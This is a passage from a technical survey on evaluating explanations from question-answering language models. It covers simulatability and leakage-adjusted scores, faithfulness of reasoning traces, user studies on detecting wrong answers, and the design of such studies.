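They had the model answer a growing share of the questions, starting with those it was most confident about, and averaged its accuracy across those shares. InstructGPT scored 59.6 without explanations and 64.4 when it wrote an explanation before answering. Adding the word-overlap score, with 64 labelled questions for training, raised this to 68.8. The improvement is useful, but word overlap is a crude test. In the manga example, the false sentence shares only one fewer word with the correct paragraph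 than a true sentence would.

The benefit was larger on a synthetic dataset where a program could check every statement exactly. Rejecting candidate answers with nonfactual explanations raised accuracy there from 52.4% to 74.8%.

### What has changed with newer models

Later models misreport passages much less. Liu and colleagues also automatically checked larger models' written reasoning for consistency and support. GPT-5-mini's reasoning passed on 96.4% of HotpotQA questions and 83.4% of MuSiQue questions. DeepSeek-V3.2's and Gemini-2.5-Flash's passed on 93% to 94% of HotpotQA questions and about 77% of MuSiQue questions. These figures aren't directly comparable with InstructGPT's because the questions were ordinary ones and a program did the checking.

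As explanations improve in this way, a good explanation becomes weaker evidence that the answer is correct. GPT-5-mini's exact match on HotpotQA was 61.0%. If this figure and the pass rate cover the same outputs, at least 35% of all outputs passed the check but did not match the reference answer. The check could therefore agree with exact match on at most 65% of outputs, compared with 61% for assuming that every answer is right. The model's F1 was 80.2, so some of those mismatches are harmless differences in wording. Even so, a test that caught half of InstructGPT's wrong answers would probably catch few of a newer model's.

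Ye and Durrett found that including example explanations in the prompt modestly raised InstructGPT's accuracy on adversarial HotpotQA, from 53.2% to 58.2%. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on six benchmarks. Example explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks, and those written by another language model were competitive with human ones. Selecting a model's own explanations by their measured faithfulness helped only slightly on average, and different faithfulness scores could lead to substantially different choices. Example explanations can evidently help a model do a task even if they don't describe its actual reasoning.

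### Predicting the answer to another question

Evaluators who measure factuality and consistency only compare texts with other texts. To learn about the model, they have to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour on other inputs.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced a test of whether a model's free-form explanation predicts its answers to related questions. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. Chen and colleagues generated related questions automatically, kept those for which people thought the explanation implied an answer, and defined precision as the share on which the model gave that answer. Because these questions differ from the original, an explanation can't score well just by restating the original answer.

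GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a BLT might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. As a check on the method, the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They found no correlation between precision and how convincing the explanation seemed to people.

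Precision has no baseline, however, so later studies make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation, and report the difference.

Hong and Roth did this with their 1,204 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, which they used to compare attributions with two kinds of written explanation. The models either reasoned step by step before answering or justified the answer afterwards. GPT-5-mini was again the judge that predicted each model's second answer. The table gives the change in exact match between prediction and actual answer, in percentage points:

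| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Top attributed sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Top sentence and words, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Top attributed word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

For Llama-3, the step-by-step reasoning corrected 332 wrong predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong. Length doesn't explain its advantage over later justifications, since the two averaged 31 and 26 words. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attributed evidence as a fluent sentence, most of the benefit disappeared, perhaps because the rewriting replaced the quoted text with a summary.

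With DeepSeek-R1 as a second judge, only part of this result held for Llama-3. The step-by-step reasoning still raised exact match by 17.9 points, but the top attributed sentence raised it by only 3.9. The benefit of the attributed sentence therefore depended heavily on the judge.

### Information about the model or about the passage

These gains may simply come from the judge learning facts about the passage. Both questions in a pair concern the same passage, so reasoning about the first may contain facts that answer the second. A judge who learns those facts can work out the correct answer, which will often match the model's answer because the model is often correct.

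In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question asks when someone founded the Office of Eastern Medicine, which the passage never mentions. The model had written that the passage contains no such office, only an Office of Western Medicine founded in 1263. With this reasoning, the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The judge needed almost no understanding of the model to do so, because the model had already written that the information was missing.

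Without the explanation, the judge guessed 1890. This would be a strange guess with the passage available, so the judge may not have been given it. The paper lists the passage among the judge's inputs, but the prompts in its appendix have fields only for the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, the reasoning and the attributed sentence both gave the judge facts that were missing from its other inputs. The 16.9-point gain would then come partly from reading a relevant sentence. A randomly chosen sentence gave a gain of 4.5 points.

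Hong and Roth tested for model-specific information by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning was worth 24.0 points for predicting Llama and 18.2 on average for predicting the other two. But this comparison changes the model being predicted, and Mistral's answers gained least whichever explanation the judge read. It is fairer to hold the predicted model fixed:

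| Model being predicted | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 19.0 and 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.3 and 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 20.1 and 21.8 |

The judge always did best with the model's own reasoning, but only by 0.4 to 5.0 points. Averaged over the three models, another model's reasoning produced about 90% of the gain. Most of the gain must therefore have come from information about the passage or the task, or from tendencies that the three models share.

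### Explanations that give the answer away

The problem is more severe when the observer predicts the answer to the question that the model has just explained. An explanation ending "so the answer is exhaustion" makes the prediction trivial. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction called LAS. The observer, a trained language model, predicts the answer three times for each item, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from it alone.

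For each item, the gain is 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. With G₁ as the average gain among leaking explanations and G₀ as the average among the others,

LAS = (G₀ + G₁)/2

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 60 to 80, so G₁ is 20/80, or 25 points. For the other 20, correct predictions fall from 12 to 11, so G₀ is −5 points. The plain gain is 19 points but LAS is 10, because the 20 explanations that don't leak count for half of the score.

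The correction can change which method looks best. These results, in percent and percentage points, are for a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Source of the explanation | Observer's accuracy with input and explanation | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| A model that answers, then explains | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| A model that argues for every option, then chooses | 88.5 | 10.3 |
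| A model that explains, then answers from the explanation | 82.2 | 3.8 |

By accuracy alone, the model that answered first wrote better explanations than people did. After the correction, they had no measurable benefit.

Human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on this dataset, since a good reason usually makes its conclusion obvious, so leaking isn't a defect in itself. LAS doesn't entirely remove the effect of leaking, because an explanation that merely restates the answer still produces a positive gain in the leaking group whenever the observer would otherwise have guessed wrong. G₀ is also unreliable when almost every explanation leaks.

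Hase and colleagues checked the automatic observer by making the predictions themselves for 600 items. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the observer's (0.53), but the gains on individual items correlated only moderately (0.29). In a separate test, crowdworkers' ratings of explanations did not follow LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

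The same idea would help with pairs of questions. An evaluator could give the judge the second question and the explanation without the model's first answer, and report separately the pairs where the judge can already predict the model's second answer. The judge should also have the full passage in every condition, so that an explanation can't earn credit just for quoting it.

### Why judges and trained students disagree

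In their training test, Hong and Roth trained two small models, or students, one on a larger model's answers alone and the other on its answers and explanations. At test time, both students received a new question and its passage, without an explanation from the larger model.

For Llama-3, training on step-by-step reasoning raised the student's exact match with the larger model by 15.3 points. The top attributed sentence raised the judge's score by 16.9 points but lowered the student's by 1.0. For Mistral, step-by-step reasoning raised the student's score by only 3.3 points, less than the 4.3 from later justifications.

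The two tests reward different things because the judge can use any fact in the explanation it is given, while the student has to learn something from many explanations that carries over to new questions. A sentence copied from one passage teaches the student little that applies to other questions, and the student can read the passage anyway. If the judge could not read the passage, that difference alone might account for most of the disagreement between the tests about attributed sentences.

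Hong and Roth argue that the student's gain from step-by-step reasoning is hard to attribute to leaked answers. That seems right, but the gain could still come from learning the task. A student that learns to reason better will answer more questions correctly, and so will agree more often with a larger model that also answers correctly. To rule this out, one would have to check whether the student reproduces the larger model's particular errors.

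They also report rank correlations between the two tests, which agree most closely for step-by-step reasoning. Each correlation covers only three models and two closely related scores, so it is weak evidence.

### Normalized gain and privileged self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing passage because each of their questions contains a complete record, such as a patient's age and symptoms. The explanation can't supply facts about the second patient that the predictor lacks. Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement in the predictor's accuracy that an explanation delivers. An improvement from 60% to 70% and one from 90% to 92.5% both score 25%, because each removes a quarter of the errors. But the score becomes unstable when the predictor is nearly always right without the explanation.

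Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points across the 18 models, averaged over five predictors. The normalized gain ranged by subject from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

A perfect score is usually out of reach because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score by asking two models each question many times and considering a hypothetical predictor that always chose the most common answer. That predictor would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

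Some explanations misled the predictors. For each of the ten models in the published breakdown, all five predictors were wrong on between 6% and 15% of explanations. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men again, although its first explanation implied that it would continue.

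The evidence for privileged self-knowledge is the exchange of explanations described earlier. In all five model families, the model's own explanation gave 1.7 to 4.3 points more normalized gain than an outside model's. This advantage held even when the outside model was stronger. Gemma 3 models also showed it, though they don't produce hidden reasoning before they answer, so access to such reasoning can't be the whole cause.

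This is good evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model. It is weaker evidence of introspection, meaning that the model observes its own processing. A model that gives great weight to age when it diagnoses heart disease may also tend to mention age when it discusses any diagnosis. Its explanation would fit its own behaviour better than an outsider's explanation would, even if the model was only justifying the answer. Asking each model to explain the same answer as though another system had given it would help to distinguish introspection from this tendency.

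### People as predictors

Most of these studies use language models as stand-ins for people. In their separate study of yes/no questions, Hong and Roth also tested 28 volunteers, who predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of 50 questions, first without its explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. These figures cover 700 predictions in each condition, so the improvement amounts to 14 more correct predictions, which could be chance. The normalized gain in accuracy is about 5%, and the rise in confidence is far out of proportion to it.

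The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a criterion that applied directly to the new question, and did little when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not addressed. They also suggest that a persuasive detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct guess. One participant reasoned that because the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger.

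The AI judges in the same study gained about 15 or 30 points, depending on the judge. Part of the difference from the human participants may come from the scoring. The AI judges could decline to guess, and the overall accuracy seems to count this as a failure. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one type of yes/no question, which is below chance. An explanation could therefore raise an AI judge's score by leading it to guess, while the human participants had to guess every time.

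In Hong and Roth's study, the AI judge made the same prediction as the participant only about 60% of the time on the questions that people answered. Chen and colleagues found much better agreement, with GPT-4 agreeing with their annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But those annotators were deciding whether an explanation logically implied an answer, while Hong and Roth's participants could use any hunch about how the model behaves. A language model may therefore be an acceptable substitute for people when judging logical implication, but a poor one for estimating what users learn.

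### From better predictions to faithfulness

Whether better prediction is evidence of faithfulness depends on the second question. Suppose a model answers the Ghanzi question and writes that Ghanzi lies in the Kalahari, which covers 900,000 km². If the second question asks which desert Ghanzi is in, a judge that has this explanation but not the passage will correctly predict that the model answers "the Kalahari". The judge would predict this equally well if the model had not followed the link from the town to the desert but had picked the only desert with a stated area, even though the explanation would then misdescribe how the model found its answer.

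A better follow-up is the test suggested earlier, which changes the text to place Ghanzi in another desert whose area is given. Only a model that follows the link should change its answer. We can distinguish between competing accounts of the model only by using questions for which they predict different answers, and randomly paired SQuAD questions weren't chosen for that.

A faithful explanation also does not necessarily help people predict a model's answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's full set of numerical weights describes it perfectly but would not help a person predict anything. A faithful explanation may also add nothing because the answer was already easy to predict.

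Step-by-step reasoning, unlike a justification written afterwards, is also part of the input when the model produces its answer, so an evaluator can alter it. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, did this with questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They edited the supporting paragraphs to imply a different answer, let the model reason from the edited version, then restored the original paragraphs and asked for the final answer. The model gives the edited answer if it follows its reasoning and the original answer if it follows the passage. They also ran the reverse test, combining reasoning from the original paragraphs with the edited paragraphs.

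They compared two ways of getting the answer. In the first, the model continued directly from its own reasoning. In the second, a separate request supplied the same reasoning as ordinary text, followed by the passage. The results for HotpotQA, with only the supporting paragraphs present, were:

| Model | Accuracy gained from the reasoning, continued / separate (points) | Followed the passage in a conflict, continued / separate |
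|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 / 4.7 | 24.0% / 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 / 8.3 | 13.6% / 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 / 3.7 | 14.1% / 60.1% |

Deleting the reasoning lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by the same amount in both arrangements, so a deletion test would have rated them as equally dependent on the reasoning. But when the reasoning conflicted with the passage, the two arrangements led to almost opposite behavior. For two of the three models, most of the difference came from the order of the reasoning and the passage.

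When the models continued from their own reasoning, the written text usually determined the answer, but this doesn't mean that every step accurately describes how the model reached it. In tests on two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning left exact match within 2.0 points of the score with the full text, while removing that line lowered it by 2.9 to 8.5 points. The last line normally contains the conclusion, so an answer can depend on the written reasoning mainly because the model copies the conclusion. This dependence doesn't show how the model reached that conclusion.

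## Testing whether explanations help people and programs detect wrong answers

People who use a question answering system usually need to decide whether to believe its answer, and rarely need to predict how the model would answer an altered question. An explanation can help them decide even if it misdescribes the model, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Counting accepted and rejected answers

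In the basic test, participants see a question, the model's answer and an explanation, and say whether the answer is right. Other participants, or the same ones on other questions, do this without the explanation or with a different one. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right and one participant responds as follows:

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 right answers | 48 | 12 |
| 40 wrong answers | 14 | 26 |

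The participant judges 74 answers correctly. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the participant accepts, here 14/40, or 35%. Overestimation is the share of all answers that the participant accepts minus the share that are right, here 62% − 60%, or 2 percentage points. It equals the share of all answers falsely accepted minus the share falsely rejected, so it can be close to zero for someone who makes many mistakes of both kinds.

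If most answers are right, an explanation that makes people trust every answer will raise their accuracy even though they catch fewer errors. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

Asking people whether an explanation helped is easier than testing whether it did, but people who accept a wrong answer don't know that the explanation misled them. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) recorded both participants' opinions and their accuracy. At least 80% of participants found the system's responses helpful in every condition that included an explanation or a confidence score. This percentage differed little between most of these conditions, although average accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 77.6%. Half of those who saw only the answer also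 called it helpful.

### A user study with three HotpotQA systems

In 2020, Schuff and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 40 participants and 25 HotpotQA questions. Each participant saw answers and explanations from one of four sources: the original system, the version that hides unselected sentences from the answering component, the version with the training penalty, and the human annotations. The researchers excluded questions whose answers a participant already knew and responses that took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes.

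Both modified systems made the answers easier to judge. The table gives changes relative to the original system, in percentage points of all judgements. The change in false rejections can be calculated from the other two columns.

| System | Correct judgements | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected sentences hidden | +9.2 | −9.3 | +0.1 |
| Training penalty | +10.8 | −6.4 | −4.4 |

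Participants overestimated the original system by 2.9 points and the version with the training penalty by 0.9, but underestimated the version with hidden sentences by 6.4. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, adds that people who used the version with hidden sentences took 4.2 seconds less per question on average.

These results are promising, but only about ten people saw each source. The systems also gave different answers to the 25 questions, so some wrong answers may have been easier to spot regardless of the explanation. Since every participant saw an explanation, the study can't show whether having one was better than having none.

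Joint F1, the leaderboard score that combines answers and supporting facts, was among the scores least aligned with these outcomes. It ranked the three systems in the reverse order of how accurately people judged their answers. The answer-location and fact-removal scores aligned better, ranking the systems correctly by how rarely people accepted wrong answers.

However, two unrelated rankings of three systems have a one in six chance of matching exactly and the same chance of being exact opposites. The study compared 19 automatic scores with ten human measures, so many perfect matches and reversals would occur by luck. Schuff says the comparison included the human annotations as a fourth system, but the published correlation of −0.97 between joint F1 and correct judgements can be reproduced only without them. The annotations have a perfect joint F1 and were the easiest to judge, so including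 them would have prevented an exact reversal.

### Ratings of fifteen systems

In 2022, Schuff and colleagues addressed the shortage of systems by using ten systems submitted to the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, which they made by combining annotated or random answers with different sets of sentences. Five crowdworkers rated each of the 15 systems, for a total of 75 crowdworkers, and each crowdworker saw 25 questions from a pool of 100.

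They rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether it helped them understand how the model had reached it. The artificial systems show that these are different questions. The first two ratings are on a scale of 1 to 7 and usability is out of 100:

| Answers | Cited sentences | Helped to judge the answer | Helped to understand the model | Usability |
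|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Supporting facts | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
| Correct | Everything in the ten paragraphs | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| Correct | Random | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Random | Supporting facts | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Random | Random | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |

People found the correct evidence useful for judging a random answer, presumably because it showed that the answer was wrong, but it didn't help them understand where the answer came from. Although the system that cited everything had a joint F1 of 0.12, people rated it slightly higher for usability than the one that cited only supporting facts. But they found its explanations less helpful and took 75 seconds per question, compared with 41.

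Schuff and colleagues compared the automatic scores with the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Most of the correlations were below 0.5. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that three pairs in four are in the same order in both rankings.

They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that would explain why some measures rise and fall together. Of 14 methods for choosing the number of factors, four favoured four factors, more than favoured any other number. The 20 measures were grouped as follows:

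- Scores for the answer, together with people's ratings of its correctness.
- Scores for supporting facts, together with joint F1 and joint exact match.
- People's ratings of usefulness, consistency and usability, together with joint precision, joint recall, the answer-location score and, weakly, completion time.
- The number of sentences and words in the explanation.

Schuff and colleagues conclude that the answer scores reflect perceived correctness, but that joint F1 doesn't correspond to any of the ratings. The second conclusion depends on a fine distinction, because joint F1 is calculated from joint precision and joint recall, which are in the same group as the ratings. Joint F1 has only a moderate association with its own group (0.55). Twenty measures are also a lot for a study of fifteen systems.

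The researchers cite S2G-large as an example of how rankings conflict. It had the fourth-best joint F1 of the submitted systems but the worst answer-location score, 0.12, about the same as for random answers. The low score is probably a scoring error. The system's F1 was 0.80 for answers and 0.88 for supporting facts, so most of its answers should have been in the sentences it cited. The scoring relied on a search for the answer's text, which may have failed because of a formatting difference such as capitalization.

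### Did the leaderboard wear out its own score?

Schuff and colleagues think joint F1 fell victim to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They calculated its correlation with the ratings for systems submitted within a twelve-month window, then moved the window forward through about three years of submissions. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak or negative.

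This could be because developers had learned to raise joint F1 in ways that did not help users, but there are more ordinary explanations. With ten systems over three years, each window has only three or four on average, so replacing one system could change the correlation considerably.

Another likely cause is that the better systems were too similar to rank. Among the five submitted systems with the lowest joint F1, from 0.45 to 0.66, average usefulness ratings ranged from 4.8 to 6.3 and never fell as joint F1 rose. The other five had joint F1 between 0.71 and 0.77 and usefulness ratings between 5.6 and 6.3. In six of their nine pairs without a tie, the system with the higher joint F1 had the lower usefulness rating. With five raters per system, differences of a tenth of a point mean little. If later submissions tended to score higher, as usually happens on a leaderboard, the correlation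 would have fallen even if nobody had exploited the score.

The data may also contain an error. The published table gives AMGN an average correctness rating of 0.9, below the 1.0 for random answers, even though AMGN was one of the higher-scoring systems, with an answer F1 of 0.83. If the analysis used the 0.9 rating, it would have weakened the correlation with perceived correctness in every window that included AMGN.

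The results therefore fit Goodhart's law but are weak evidence for it. A better test would repeat the analysis with a score that developers were not trying to raise, such as answer location. If that score's link to the human ratings weakened just as much, developers' efforts to raise joint F1 would not be the cause. Either way, it is sound advice to recheck automatic scores against human ratings from time to time.

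### Spoken and on-screen evidence

González and colleagues studied open-domain question answering, where the system searches a large collection, in this case Wikipedia, for evidence. They used questions people had typed into Google, selected so that the system answered half of them correctly. In each of seven conditions, 75 crowdworkers judged 40 answers. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by rejecting.

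All the explanations came with the title of the Wikipedia article and a calibrated confidence score, meaning one adjusted to match how often the system is right. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Presentation | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| With a summary written by a person | 71.3% | Not tested |
| With the sentence containing the answer | 75.6% | 74.7% |
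| With the whole paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The confidence score alone gave an improvement of 11 points, so a study that compares explanations only with a bare answer can't show whether they help more than a confidence score would. A spoken sentence added another 7.5 points, but a spoken paragraph was not significantly better than confidence alone, and nearly 65% of listeners found it too long. On screen, the paragraph did slightly better than the sentence, but not significantly so.

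Every type of explanation led people to accept more right answers than they did with confidence alone. The rate of false acceptances fell from 40% with confidence alone to 34% with a spoken sentence, 32% with a sentence on screen and 30% with a paragraph on screen. The spoken paragraph and the summary did not significantly reduce it.

González and colleagues classified the questions on which explanations misled people. In 60% to 65% of the errors, the passage was on topic but did not answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, citing a passage that described him as a Portuguese priest and friar. In another 30% to 35%, the passage shared wording with the question. The system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams, citing a sentence that listed 30 teams across two leagues, with 15 in each. Many people accepted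 the answer even though the sentence contradicted it. This resembles how Jia and Liang's added sentences mislead models, so highlighting a misleading sentence won't necessarily expose the error.

The study probably overstates the benefit of explanations somewhat, because the researchers removed questions where the answer was right but the explanation failed to justify it. The Ghanzi output is a case of this kind, and it might lead someone to reject a correct answer. The study also didn't compare the on-screen explanations with an on-screen baseline, so their advantage over confidence may come partly from reading instead of listening.

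In another study, participants made the same kind of judgement on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The explanations, in a format introduced in *QED* (2020), mark the sentence that contains the answer and show how its parts correspond to the question. González and colleagues describe the improvement in accuracy as marginal. The study's researchers wrote the explanations by hand to simulate a hypothetical model, so they tested the format and did not claim that a real model had reasoned this way.

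### Sub-questions as explanations

For a multi-hop question, a system could also show the model's answer to each step separately. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) tried this on HotpotQA in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. One question asks when the band that sang "With or Without You" formed. The model also answers "Which band sang 'With or Without You'?" and "What year did U2 form?", and the user sees all three answers.

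This could work because the model's mistakes tend to occur together. It answered 85% of sub-questions correctly when its main answer was right, but 64% when its main answer was wrong.

Fifty participants judged 100 answers, half of them wrong. Each participant saw 20 questions in each of five conditions, and never the same question twice. In four of the conditions, they did not see the passages:

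| What participants saw besides the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer | 58.2% |
| The answer and the sub-questions | 56.6% |
| The answer, the sub-questions and their answers | 63.5% |
| The sub-questions and their answers, without the main answer | 53.1% |

The sub-questions helped only when participants also saw the model's answers to them, and the benefit was entirely in catching wrong answers. The published scores imply that participants accepted just over 80% of right answers with or without this help, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from about 67% to about 55%.

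These sub-questions were unusually good. In a second experiment, 30 new participants judged 60 of the questions with sub-questions from three automatic systems. Their accuracy was 58.3%, 57.7% and 53.1%, depending on the system. None of these is clearly better than the 58.2% for the answer alone, though that figure comes from different participants and all 100 questions.

The second experiment gives another reason to distrust ratings. People usually ranked the quality of sub-questions from a system called ONUS above that of sub-questions from DecompRC. But participants judged answers more accurately with DecompRC's sub-questions (57.7% against 53.1%), a statistically significant difference.

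Sub-answers are a useful check on a model, but they don't show how it answered the main question. The model received each sub-question separately and might never have identified the band when it answered the main question.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

Chatbots usually justify their answers whether or not anyone asks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, examined how these justifications affected 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity so they could control whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

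Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Adding either one made participants more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

This seems to conflict with González and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different kinds of explanation. González and colleagues showed people text from Wikipedia, which can contradict the answer, as in the baseball example. Kim and colleagues showed them details that a language model had written to support its own answer. If those details consistently support the answer, a reader with no other information has little chance of noticing an error. Links let readers check the answer, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely followed them.

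Explanations that contradicted themselves also led people to rely less on wrong answers than consistent explanations did. This evidence is weaker because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The contradictions arose naturally, so those three explanations may have differed from the others in other ways too.

As models learn to write more consistent explanations, readers will lose this warning sign.

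### Letting a program judge the answer

A program can look for patterns in explanations that people would overlook. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, trained programs called calibrators to estimate whether a model's answer is right. The model was a version of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, and they tested it on adversarial SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages from the web. The calibrator works without access to the model's internals:

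1. LIME or SHAP scores each word of the question and passage by its contribution to the answer.
2. A program labels each word with its part of speech and notes whether it is in the question or the passage.
3. The program adds up the scores for each type of word. One total, for example, covers proper nouns in the question.
4. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns from 500 answers already marked right or wrong which totals tend to accompany right answers.
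5. For a new answer, the forest's estimate replaces the model's own confidence.

Ye and colleagues had written a rule by hand that used the scores of names and numbers in a SQuAD question to predict whether misleading sentences would change a model's answer. The calibrator learns such rules from data.

To evaluate it, Ye and Durrett averaged the model's F1 over growing shares of the questions, safest first, much as in their study of InstructGPT. A random order would give roughly the F1 for all questions, which is the first row of the table. The calibrator without attributions knows which types of word the text contains but not how much they contributed:

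| How the questions were ordered | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| By the model's confidence | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| By a calibrator without attributions | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| By a calibrator with SHAP | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| By a calibrator with LIME | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

On adversarial SQuAD, ranking questions by the model's confidence was hardly better than ordering them at random. Adding LIME's attributions raised the calibrator's score by 6.4 points there, but by only 1.1 and 1.6 points on the other two datasets. On the quarter of adversarial SQuAD questions that the calibrator with attributions rated most likely to be answered correctly, the model reached 92.3 F1, about the same as on ordinary SQuAD.

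The large gain probably comes from the artificial way AddSent builds its sentences. It always changes names, numbers or other key words from the question, so a calibrator can learn a rule specific to this kind of attack. The transfer tests fit this explanation. The LIME calibrator trained on adversarial SQuAD scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, below the 75.7 for the model's own confidence. The one trained on HotpotQA scored 68.8 on adversarial SQuAD, also below the model's confidence. Calibrators did transfer between HotpotQA and TriviaQA in both directions, though the gains were small.

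If a developer can retrain the model, that may be a better use of the same 500 examples. Further training raised the averaged F1 to 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD and 82.5 on HotpotQA, but the calibrator remained slightly better on TriviaQA. LIME and SHAP also require a lot of computation because they run the model on many altered copies of each question.

A calibrator's success doesn't show that the attributions are faithful, because the calibrator only needs the attribution scores to follow different patterns for right and wrong answers. Even the random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment would meet that requirement.

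### Designing a new study

The comparison should include three conditions besides the explanation under test: the answer alone, the answer with a calibrated confidence score, and the answer with text about as long as the explanation but selected by a simple method, such as choosing the passage sentences that share the most words with the question. The third condition shows whether people benefit from the explanation method or just from having something relevant to read. All conditions should use the same answers, so that no group gets errors that are easier to spot.

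For multi-hop and adversarial questions, the wrong answers should include some taken from a distractor and some reached by skipping a hop. The right answers should include some with incomplete explanations, in the proportion that the system produces them. Making half of the answers wrong provides more data on false acceptances, but it may make people more suspicious than they would be with a reliable system. To check for this, a smaller group could see answers at the system's real error rate.

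A study needs enough people as well as enough questions. Suppose an explanation lowers false acceptances from 40% to 30%. If all judgements were independent, each condition would need about 350 judgements of wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But some people are more trusting than others, so judgements by the same person are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1 and each person judges 20 wrong answers, each condition needs nearly three times as many judgements, which takes about 50 people. Detecting a fall from 40% to 34% would take about 150 people per condition.

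Adding participants can't make up for having too few questions. González and colleagues used 120 questions in total, and in each condition most errors occurred on about 50 of them, largely the same ones across conditions. With 25 questions, a few confusing ones could determine the result. The statistical analysis should account for differences between questions as well as between people, as theirs did.

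Xie and colleagues showed each participant every condition, with different questions for each, which removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. However, participants may apply what they learned from one type of explanation to the next. Using a separate group for each condition avoids this but requires more participants.

Participants should know about as much about the subject as the intended users and have the same access to the passages or a search engine. Their pay should reflect how much each kind of mistake would matter to a real user. González and colleagues' participants lost nothing by rejecting a right answer, whereas a real user would have to look for the answer elsewhere.

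Evaluators should report false acceptances, false rejections and time per question separately. Schuff and colleagues suggest ranking systems without combining measures. In their method, a system ranks first if every system that beats it on one measure does worse on another. In their ratings, eight of the fifteen systems tied for first, including the one that paired random answers with the correct supporting facts. Evaluators who use such a ranking should therefore set a minimum answer accuracy first.
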